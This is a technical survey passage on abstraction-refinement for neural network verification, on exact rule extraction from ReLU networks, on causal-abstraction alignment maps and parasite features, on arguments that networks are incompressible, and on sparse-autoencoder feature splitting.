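*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. An input $x$ feeds two hidden neurons with weights 10 and 1, and these feed the output with weights 3 and 4. For positive $x$, the output is $3 \cdot 10x + 4 \cdot x = 34x$. Both neurons are pos and inc, so merging them keeps the larger incoming weight, 10, and adds the outgoing weights, $3 + 4 = 7$. The merged network's output is $70x$.

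The merged output is higher because the merged neuron's value, $10x$, replaces both original values and is at least as large as either. The same reasoning works in larger networks. Larger weights on non-negative values give a larger sum, and raising an inc neuron can only raise the output. Merged dec neurons get smaller weights, which lower their values, and lowering a dec neuron can also only raise the output. Both cases require the values from the layer below to be non-negative. ReLU guarantees this for every layer except the first hidden layer, where the network's inputs must be non-negative.

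### Splitting them again

Suppose $x$ lies between 20 and 21 and the property is that the output never exceeds 800. The original network satisfies it, since its output is at most $34 \cdot 21 = 714$. But the merged network outputs 1,400 at $x = 20$, where the original outputs 680, so the verifier finds a spurious counterexample. The only possible refinement is to split the merged neuron. This restores the original network and ends the loop, so the verifier has to check two networks instead of one.

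In a larger network, the tool has to choose which neuron to separate from its group. It looks for one whose incoming weights and value on the counterexample both differ greatly from those of the merged neuron. In an example from Elboher and colleagues, three neurons with values of 1, 4 and 2 on the counterexample are merged into one with a value of 4. Their weights from the relevant input are also 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron's weight is 4. Multiplying the two differences gives scores of 9, 0 and 4, so the tool separates the first neuron and leaves the other two merged. If one split doesn't remove the counterexample, the tool splits again.

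Each split lowers the abstract network's output or leaves it unchanged, but never takes it below the original's. The order of the merges doesn't affect the result, so an abstract network is just a grouping of the sorted neurons. The bound for finite systems therefore applies, and repeated splitting must end. Once every neuron is in its own group, the abstract network gives the same outputs as the original, so any counterexample it produces is real. The loop then stops, provided the underlying verifier can finish its check.

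### The fully refined network can be larger than the original

Full refinement restores the sorted network, which can have four times as many hidden neurons as the original network. The main experiments used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Sorting raises this to as many as 1,200, and merging as far as possible then leaves at most four per layer, or 24 in all. The loop could then make up to 1,176 splits, and the network would be back to its original size of 300 hidden neurons after 276 of them, less than a quarter of the maximum.

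In the hand-worked example, full refinement restores the original network exactly, because both neurons already fit a category and sorting adds no neurons. In general, the fully refined network gives the same outputs as the original but can be larger. The additional neurons are copies with the same incoming weights, so an encoding could store the larger network in little more space than the original. But the copies can slow down a verifier, which may have to consider separately whether each one is active.

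### How large the networks were when the loop stopped

Elboher and colleagues added their loop to Marabou, an existing verifier, and compared it with Marabou alone on ACAS Xu. One set of 90 queries covered two properties on each of the 45 networks. Another 900 queries tested robustness, meaning whether a small change to an input can change the advice. Each query had a 20-hour limit.

| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
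|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Median time for Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Average final network (original: 310 neurons) | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The sizes include input and output neurons, and the medians cover only the queries that both versions solved.

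On the property queries, the final network was larger on average than the original, so by neuron count the typical refinement ended at or near the full network. Yet the loop was about 60 times faster at the median. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier to check because many of the original neurons were still merged. Neuron count is therefore an imperfect measure of how hard a network is to verify.

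The robustness queries ended with much smaller networks, but the loop solved 88 fewer of them than Marabou alone did. The average of 104.4 probably understates how large the abstract networks usually became, because it leaves out the 95 unsolved queries, on which the loop may have kept splitting until time ran out.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, ran the same tool on 900 robustness queries for ACAS Xu, with smaller input changes and a one-hour limit, and obtained much larger networks. On the queries it solved, the tool stopped with an average of 684 to 887 hidden neurons, depending on its settings, compared with 300 in the original network.

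This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 104.4, since a smaller input change should make robustness easier to prove. Perhaps larger changes produce more real counterexamples, which even a very coarse network can reveal, so the loop stops early. Liu and colleagues attribute the large networks mainly to the sorting step, which quadruples the network before merging begins.

### What later work changed

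Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, sorts neurons only into inc and dec, so it at most doubles the size of the network. Besides merging neurons, it can replace a neuron with a constant, using the neuron's highest possible value if it is inc and its lowest if it is dec. This can be more accurate than merging two neurons with very different weights. In one of their examples, the original network outputs 5, a merged version outputs 15, and a version with one neuron held constant outputs 7.

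With these changes, the average final network had between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original. At the largest input change tested, NARv solved 886 of the 900 queries, while two versions of the older tool solved 327 and 233. NARv's advantage is greatest on hard queries. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, NARv took longer than Marabou alone for the smallest input change, but for the largest it solved 20 of 25 queries, while Marabou solved seven.

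Cohen and colleagues changed the property as well as the network. In the hand-worked example, the merged network's output is at least 1,400 over the whole input range and the original's is at most 714, so merging adds at least 686. The tool can therefore raise the limit from 800 to 1,486 when it checks the merged network. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, so the proof succeeds without a split. On ACAS Xu and three digit-recognition networks, this method finished 2,674 queries and the older loop finished 1,618.

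In the example, however, the bound of 714 already proves that the original network never exceeds 800, so the merged network is unnecessary. The same is true whenever a raised limit leads to a proof. The merged output can't fall below its own lower bound, so it can stay under the raised limit only if the original network's upper bound was already under the old limit. The additional proofs must therefore come from better bounds, although raising the limit can still filter out spurious counterexamples. The results on ACAS Xu fit this reading. With the crudest way of computing bounds, the new method finished 397 queries, as many as the older loop, and with a better way of computing them it finished 851.

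A third improvement, from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022), reduces repeated work. Verifiers search by assuming that a neuron is active (has a positive value) or inactive, then exploring each case. Suppose that the verifier finds no counterexample in which a merged inc neuron is active. After the tool splits that neuron in two, no counterexample can have both parts active, provided that the rest of the search matches, so the verifier can skip that case. Over 1,080 queries, this reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. The bookkeeping took about 82 seconds of an average 885-second run. The method makes refinement faster but does not keep the final network small.

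More recent methods can avoid the growth caused by sorting. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons with similar ranges of values and adds an interval wide enough to cover the resulting error, so the original layer's output always lies within the abstract layer's output. Because the interval covers errors in both directions, the method does not need to separate neurons that raise the output from those that lower it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) refines abstract networks of this kind to explain single predictions.

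Refinement can still take exponential time in the worst case. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) lets a verifier return graded answers instead of only "safe" or "unsafe", which can reduce the number of refinements in practice. But it proves that the resulting problem is still NP-complete, and the number of refinements can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A loop that only splits neurons avoids that growth, but each check can take exponential time.

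### A table with one entry per input

A loop that divides the inputs, instead of the neurons, tends towards a table that lists each input with its answer. It reaches this table when each group holds a single input. The table is perfectly accurate for the inputs it lists but doesn't cover any others. The city-language experiment by Li and colleagues was heading towards such a table.

A short, complete table can still omit what the researcher wanted to know. In the Boolean task that Li and colleagues used, an eight-row table covers every combination of the three tests. But the two formulas the network might be computing produce the same eight rows, so the table doesn't show which one the network computes.

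### Exact rules that outgrow the network

A ReLU network can also be rewritten as explicit rules. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so once we know which neurons are active for an input, the network reduces to one linear formula. The inputs that share a set of active neurons form a linear region. A list of every region and its formula describes the network exactly.

A decision tree arranges the same information as a series of tests of whether particular neurons are active. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, and notes that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts a network with $n$ neurons into a tree of depth $n$, which can have up to $2^n$ endpoints, or leaves. That number is a serious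 obstacle to writing out the tree, but Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, treat it as an advantage of networks, because $n$ neurons are enough to represent a tree with $2^n$ leaves.

Many of those leaves are impossible to reach. In a network with 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the 10-dimensional input space, so the number of regions is the number of pieces that 100 such boundaries can cut the space into.

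Let $R(n,d)$ be the largest number of pieces that $n$ boundaries can make in $d$ dimensions. The earlier boundaries cut the newest one into at most $R(n-1,d-1)$ parts, and each part divides one existing piece in two. This gives

$$R(n,d) = R(n-1,d) + R(n-1,d-1), \qquad R(n,d) = \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

Three lines in a plane, for example, make at most $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$ pieces. For the 100-neuron layer,

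$$R(100,10) = \sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{100}{i} \approx 1.94 \times 10^{13},$$

or about 19 trillion regions. The layer itself has only 1,100 parameters: 1,000 weights and 100 constants. Writing out a formula for each region would take 11 numbers per region, or over 200 trillion numbers in all.

This maximum is far below the $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, leaves of the full tree, and a particular network may not reach it. For networks with more layers, *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) cites a 2014 result with the same binomial sum multiplied by a factor for each earlier layer, so depth can increase the number of regions much further.

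Counting a network's linear regions exactly is hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) identify six definitions of a region in common use. For one network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, these give counts from 3 to 7. Under all six definitions, exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always works. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. A researcher may therefore not be able to tell in advance how large the list of rules will be.

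Listing only the regions that a dataset reaches would shorten the list, since 60,000 training images can reach at most 60,000 regions. But if almost every image falls in its own region, the list is again a table with one entry per input.

Exact rewriting does not always lead to collapse. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert networks that choose an action into decision trees, omitting branches that no input can reach. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the tree's size grows only polynomially with the network's width. But the number of inputs appears in the exponent, so this bound is useful mainly for small control tasks. Their tasks had two and four inputs, and every conversion took less than a minute.

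The paper's simplest example is a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and three possible actions. Its tree has three leaves and selects the first action if the second input is at most 0.001 and the third action otherwise. A reader can see from the tree that the network ignores the first input and never selects the second action, neither of which is obvious from the weights.

### When a collapsed result is still useful

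A proof is valid regardless of the size of the abstraction used to produce it. Once a verifier has shown that a collision-avoidance network always gives the right advice for distant aircraft, the analyst can discard the abstract network and keep the result. The abstract network's size matters only if it slows the proof. In the property queries on ACAS Xu, the final abstract networks were larger on average than the originals, but abstraction still saved many hours of computation.

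The trees of Chang and colleagues are useful in the same way. Their method keeps the network as the controller and uses the tree only to prove that the controller reaches its goal. Checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on one task and up to twice as fast on the other. A tree too large for anyone to read could still provide this speedup, because only the verifier has to process it.

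An explanation meant for a person is different, because the abstraction is the result. A researcher who ends up with a copy of the network still has the object that was hard to understand at the start. A list of 19 trillion rules is no better as an explanation, even though every rule is simple and correct.

Part of a collapsed description can still help. For any one input to the 100-neuron network, the output follows a linear formula with 11 numbers, and a person can see from it which input variables raise or lower the output. This explains the network's behaviour within one region. A general explanation would require a pattern that holds across many regions, which a list of regions does not provide.

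## Complexity hidden in the alignment map

An account of a network can collapse even if its high-level model has only two variables, because the alignment map can do the computation that the account attributes to the network. Counting only the high-level model's variables does not reveal this kind of collapse.

### A map that does part of the computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how this happens with a small circuit that solves the hierarchical equality task on four binary inputs. One gate, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches. Another, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. No gate records whether the second pair matches.

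The usual high-level model has a variable for each pair, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and outputs True if the two are equal. An alignment map can still connect this model to the circuit by setting $B_1$ equal to $D_1$ and making $B_2$ true whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is True, the second pair must match too.

With this map, every swap gives the predicted result. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so that $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both true, and the first pair does not match in the source. Swapping in the source's value of $B_1$ makes $B_1$ false and leaves $B_2$ true, so the high-level model predicts False. To apply this swap to the circuit, the map must make $D_1$ false and $D_2$ equal to it, so the circuit also outputs False. But the output only copies $D_2$, so changing $D_1$ alone would have left it at True, which means that the comparison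 of the two pairs happens in the map.

Geiger, Harding and Icard reasonably use the example to show that the same system can be divided into variables in more than one way. Here the map adds only one comparison, but an unrestricted map can add as much computation as the high-level model needs.

### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted map can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm that solves it. The map must be reversible and must treat each layer separately, but it can otherwise be as complicated as necessary. The theorem has five assumptions:

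1. Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every output remains reachable from every layer, meaning that some activation vector there would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
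5. The network answers every input correctly.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though the paper cites evidence that this is rare in practice.

The proof has two parts. The first covers the activation vectors that the network produces on ordinary inputs. The map gives each vector a code, which is a list of numbers as long as the vector. Any one number in the code is enough to identify the input, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. The number assigned to a variable therefore determines that variable's value.

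The second part deals with swaps, which take one variable's number from the source's code and the rest from the base's code. The numbers in this mixed code identify two different inputs, so no ordinary input produces it, and the map can translate it back into any activation vector not already in use. The high-level model specifies the right answer for the swap, and by the third assumption some vector makes the network give that answer. Slightly different vectors give the same answer, so every mixed code can have its own. The network's answer then matches the high-level model's on every swap. For models with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

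This construction uses nothing about how the network solves the task. In the version of hierarchical equality with 81 inputs, suppose the map places both variables in the same layer. A code can then combine three inputs, one for each variable and one for everything else, so the map has to handle $81^3 = 531{,}441$ codes. Only 81 of these occur without a swap. A table of the network's answers has only 81 entries, so an account that lists all 531,441 codes has collapsed, even though its high-level model still has two variables. A shorter map could work out the input from the activations and run the algorithm on it instead of storing the answers, but the algorithm would then be running in the map.

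### Experiments with more powerful maps

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. For the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best ones to assign to each variable. The linear map is the kind DAS uses. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding or widening layers.

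They first tested a three-layer network that solved a version of hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for the pair variables dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher could take this as evidence that the network computes these variables early and has combined them by the third layer. But with a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network computes the variables. The most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

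Training did not always find a good map. One hypothesis was that the network copies the first of its four input vectors and then computes the answer in a single step. All three kinds of map scored about 50% on this hypothesis. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the non-linear map was too small to use it.

The second task was indirect object identification. The network reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The high-level model has one binary variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the swaps took place in the middle layer.

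Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. IIA was lower for the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, possibly because their activations became concentrated in a few directions late in training.

For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test throughout training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000.

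| Alignment map | IIA during training of the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Near perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Near perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's accuracy |

With the eight-layer map, IIA cannot distinguish the trained model from a random one. The two models differ in how simple a map can be and still succeed, so the size of the map is part of the evidence about the network. An analyst who reports only IIA omits that evidence.

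The theorem does not cover the random models, because they do not solve the task. Their perfect scores also depend on which swaps the test includes. If an input is its own source, the swap leaves the network's output unchanged, and a random network's output is usually wrong, whatever the map. Including such swaps would expose an untrained network, but not a trained one that solves the task by a different algorithm. Testing on unseen inputs can also help, since maps trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names.

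### Is linearity a principled limit?

Philosophers had a similar debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, early accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the transitions match. "Triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a stricter account based on causal abstraction, in which the system and the computation must also respond to interventions in the same way. They accept that this leaves open which mappings to allow, and warn that loose limits could lead researchers to find too many representations. They think the best way to approach these questions is through generalisation and prediction.

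The theorem strengthens the case for limiting the alignment map, since it shows that matching responses to interventions is not enough. Interpretability work usually requires the map to be linear. The proof does not work under that limit, because a linear map cannot send each mixed code to a separately chosen destination. The Pythia results also seem to favour the limit, since linear maps only did well once the model could do the task. Sutter, Minder and their co-authors are inclined to see this as support for the hypothesis that networks represent information linearly, but they say they cannot justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too may have learned part of the task.

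Networks are non-linear, so there is no general reason to expect their variables to be linear. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. A linear map can handle a circle by isolating the plane that contains it and swapping the whole plane. But if a network stored one variable as the angle around the circle and another as the distance from its centre, no linear map could swap the angle and always leave the distance unchanged. An analyst restricted to linear maps would then reject a correct account of the network.

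Researchers had already faced this problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the property instead of revealing what the network represents, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also make a false account look correct. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Suppose someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. A linear map can still make gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

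Under a linear map, swapping a variable that occupies one axis changes the base activations $h_b$ to

$$h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w.$$

Here $h_s$ stands for the source's activations. The map reads the variable along direction $r$ and writes the change along direction $w$. Reversibility requires $r \cdot w = 1$, but the two directions can otherwise differ.

Suppose the first coordinate is gender, with $-1$ for masculine and $+1$ for feminine, and the second controls the verb, which is plural if the coordinate is positive. Two sentences with singular subjects might have activations $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. If the map reads along $r = (1,0)$ and writes along $w = (1,1)$, swapping from the feminine sentence into the masculine one adds $2w$ and gives $(1,1)$. The difference in gender has changed the verb coordinate, so the verb becomes plural even though both subjects are singular.

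A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can transfer at most half of the difference in gender. In this example it reaches only $(0,0)$, so the verb does not become plural. If the two genders were at $-2$ and $+2$, it could reach $(0,1)$, and the verb would change. Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can produce these false alignments, which they call parasite features, although rotations need stricter conditions.

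They then trained maps to find a made-up rule in real models. Under this rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They compared a rotation with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to two axes. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer for each map, the adjusted map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the rotation. In GPT-2-medium, the rotation did just as well, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with about 12 for the adjusted map. So a rotation, the standard kind of map, can also make a nonsensical rule look fairly convincing.

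A stricter test would reject this rule. Swapping between two sentences with feminine subjects should give a plural verb, but the model keeps the singular. The researchers trained the maps to leave the output unchanged in such cases, which is correct only if the model already follows the rule.

Their other main example is harder to dismiss, because the model does solve the task. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis in an existing interpretability benchmark is that it uses a variable for carrying the one. $27 + 64 = 91$ has a carry and $18 + 11 = 29$ doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should give 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the adjusted map found one that worked.

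Sutter and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the model uses this carry signal. First, removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof. Second, they trained maps to make the same carry signal change the sum by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. Since the method can make a carry worth 3, its success with 10 is little evidence that the model treats a carry as worth 10. The model may still represent the carry in some non-linear way.

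The definition of a parasite feature is less secure than these results because it requires the two directions to be causally unrelated in the model, and the paper defines that condition only informally. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a narrower kind of illusion, in which one of the directions has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction does not by itself make an account unfaithful.

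Requiring the alignment map to be linear is therefore more convenient than principled. It rules out the construction in the theorem, but it can also exclude variables that a network uses and admit some that it does not.

### What a measure of size must count

Counting the high-level model and the map but ignoring disagreements leaves a loophole, because an account can become smaller by failing on the difficult cases. The total size therefore has three parts:

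$$|A| = |H| + |M| + |E|.$$

$H$ is the high-level model. $M$ is the alignment map, including the choice of layer and position. $E$ is the leftover error, meaning the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour where the account is wrong.

The map can be the largest part even when it is linear. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, so choosing one direction for the carry variable means setting 4,095 free numbers, although the variable holds a single bit. A map with separate directions for reading and writing has 8,190. Counting the map would make the parasitic carry variable about twice as complex as one found by a rotation, but its much higher accuracy could easily justify the added complexity. To reject the parasitic variable, the analyst still has to test whether the model uses those directions when nobody is intervening.

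## Whether a small faithful abstraction exists

A refinement loop can end with a small, faithful abstraction only if there is one to find. Some researchers doubt that there is one for networks that do anything difficult. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A capable network stores a great deal of information about its task.
2. A faithful abstraction has to reproduce that information.
3. Therefore, no faithful abstraction of a capable network is much smaller than the network.

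If this is right, a loop that insists on faithfulness will always collapse on such networks, however cleverly it refines.

### The case for incompressibility

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, begin by noting that a programmer can write, in fewer than 100 lines of code, a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people who study the code understand it. But training then sets millions of weights, and nobody can tell from inspecting them how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

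Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short list for Go. They think playing Go well depends on a long tail of rules, so a player who has learned any small number of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest. Writers of Go manuals have tried for centuries to distil the game and have largely failed.

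Recognising objects may be just as hard to summarise, because the world is full of details that don't follow from any general rule. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song has red ones. People can recognise about 30,000 categories of object, and they seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language alone. A network with similar abilities has to get similar information from its training data, and Lillicrap and Kording expect most of it to be hard to compress.

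In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare the size of a model with the size of an explanation that a person can hold in mind. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They accept that researchers can compress a model by keeping only its main features, but argue that this loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie.

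### What the complexity theorem proves

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the argument a mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Let $f$ be the network's function and $g$ the explanation's. Rao proves that

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some input } x,$$

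where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof takes a few lines. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

The theorem is correct, but $K(f)$ can be far smaller than the file of weights. For example, on the Boolean task that Li and colleagues used, a one-line formula almost always gives the same answer as GPT-2-small. No algorithm can compute $K(f)$ in general, so nobody can use the theorem to show that a particular network is close to its minimum size.

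A short program can also be useless as an explanation. If a Go network learns only by playing against itself, the rules of the game, the training code and the random seed determine every weight, at least on hardware that repeats calculations exactly. Together they might fill a few dozen pages, so $K(f)$ is small. But running that program just repeats the training. Lillicrap and Kording want a short description that a person can use to work out why the network prefers one move to another, and Kolmogorov complexity measures only length.

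The theorem also guarantees only that there is at least one error, and for most purposes an abstraction that is wrong on one input in a trillion would be good enough. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in a related bound for systems that produce random outputs, such as language models. The bound shows that an explanation that is too short cannot match the best possible predictions exactly, but it doesn't clearly relate the explanation's length to how much worse its predictions are.

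Rao does claim a stronger result for random functions, which is that an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong. Suppose a function assigns a random bit to each of $N$ inputs, so that its table takes $N$ bits. By a standard result in coding theory, a description that is wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs needs about

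$$N\,(1 - H(\delta)) \text{ bits}, \qquad H(\delta) = -\delta \log_2 \delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

If the analyst accepts errors on 25% of inputs, a random function's description shrinks to about 19% of the table. At 10% errors it shrinks to 53%, and at 1% only to 92%, so random functions compress little when errors must be rare. A trained network is more likely to be compressible, because it could not do well on unfamiliar inputs unless its function had some regularity.

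### Weak points in the argument

Capable networks store a lot of information, but less than their number of weights suggests. Lillicrap and Kording themselves cite work that compressed networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, to about 100,000 free parameters. Another of their references describes a network that matches the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, with a fiftieth of the parameters. A smaller network that scores equally well may misclassify different images, so it is not necessarily a faithful abstraction of the original. Still, these results suggest that much of a large network is redundant.

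Although redundancy allows networks to be compressed, Lillicrap and Kording point out that the compressed networks are no easier to understand, and 100,000 numbers are far too many for a person to read. The argument is more convincing with the weaker conclusion that no faithful abstraction of a capable network is small enough for a person to grasp.

The claim that a faithful abstraction must reproduce everything the network has stored is more doubtful. Someone who knows that a dictionary is in alphabetical order can explain how to look up any word without knowing the definitions. Similarly, an account of a network could describe how it retrieves facts without including the facts themselves. The positional account of Gemma is an example, because it applies whatever the names are. Predicting an answer from such an account also requires the text or the network's stored facts, but the account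 can be short and still describe the retrieval faithfully.

This also answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about file sizes. A paragraph on how a model looks up capital cities would leave out the capitals themselves, so its brevity would not show that the model could be smaller. But this answer holds only if the network keeps its facts separate from the mechanisms that use them, which researchers have to establish case by case. In Llama, Li and colleagues could not cleanly isolate even the information about which language people speak in a city.

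Lillicrap and Kording hold that people can understand a network's architecture, training objective and learning rule, but not what it learns from its data. Knowing these three things explains how the network came to be as it is. It is much less help in predicting what the network will do with a particular input, because that depends on what it learned.

The argument also assumes that an abstraction must cover the network's whole function, but an analyst may have only one question. Clarke and colleagues could find a bug in the Fujitsu design without modelling every variable in full. Rao likewise argues that a network's behaviour in one region of its inputs can have a much simpler explanation than its behaviour as a whole. The theorem allows this, since the analyst can replace $f$ with its restriction to the relevant inputs. If all of the network's complexity concerns inputs that never arise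 in practice, a short explanation can have no error on the inputs that do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's own proposal is unlikely to succeed unless some important questions about models have fairly simple answers. They recommend studying models from the top down, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule. Their preferred method, representation engineering, looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty.

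Lillicrap and Kording are less hopeful about such analogies. A few variables, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a simplified model of something like eye movements could be useful, but doubt that one could perform a task as complicated as recognising objects.

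### Full understanding as a research goal

Some researchers still aim to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends this as a bet with a large payoff and concedes that it may prove impossible. The post compares it with debugging software. A programmer who only prints values gets a few clues at a time, while one who steps through the code may discover several mistaken assumptions at once. Future systems will probably also differ a lot from current ones, so it helps to know why a safety method works and therefore when it might fail.

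As evidence that the goal is worth pursuing, the author points out that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2-small identifies indirect objects. At 64 channels per head, that is over 1,500 channels, and the explanation did not cover the model's other main components. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The author acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained the newer models to be easy to interpret. The author also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of interpretability, so researchers measure progress with weaker ones.

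One commenter replied that AI systems inherit much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. A more modest aim would be to answer any particular question given enough time. The commenter thought this was also unachievable if the answer had to be certain, because someone would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network could overturn it.

This is a serious problem for questions about whether a model would ever do something, such as deceive its users. Program verification offers a partial solution, since an over-approximation can rule out an error without much detail. But the abstraction doesn't always stay small, as the ACAS Xu property queries showed.

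Another reader suggested that each small region of the data might have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. Each explanation could then be short and faithful, but the full collection might be as unmanageable as a list of linear regions.

### What feature dictionaries recover

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide one test of whether networks have a compact description. If a network's activations consist of a fixed set of concepts, an SAE's reconstruction error should approach zero and its features should stabilize as its dictionary grows. A falling error alone is weak evidence, because a larger dictionary can reduce it by splitting the same structure into finer features.

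Suppose a network stores a quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, as some networks do with days of the week. An SAE has $N$ features pointing in evenly spaced directions, and it may use only one at a time. The nearest feature is at most an angle of $\pi/N$ away, so the squared error is at most $\sin^2(\pi/N)$.

| Features in the dictionary | Largest squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.15 |
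| 16 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.01 |

Each time the dictionary doubles, the features cover arcs half as wide, which researchers call feature splitting. The error eventually falls by about three quarters with each doubling but never reaches zero, so a loop that adds features until the error disappears will not terminate. If the SAE could use two features at once, four features, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, could reconstruct every point exactly.

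In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that allowing more active features has its own drawback in GPT-2. For a dictionary of 12,288 features, raising the limit from 32 active features to 128 reduced the reconstruction error by about a third, from 1.35 to 0.89. But as the limit rose, rare features that were active on a text became less likely to stay active on a paraphrase of it, with the average rate falling from 64.5% to 49.7%. Quadrupling the number of features in the dictionary made little difference to this rate, which stayed between 57% and 59%.

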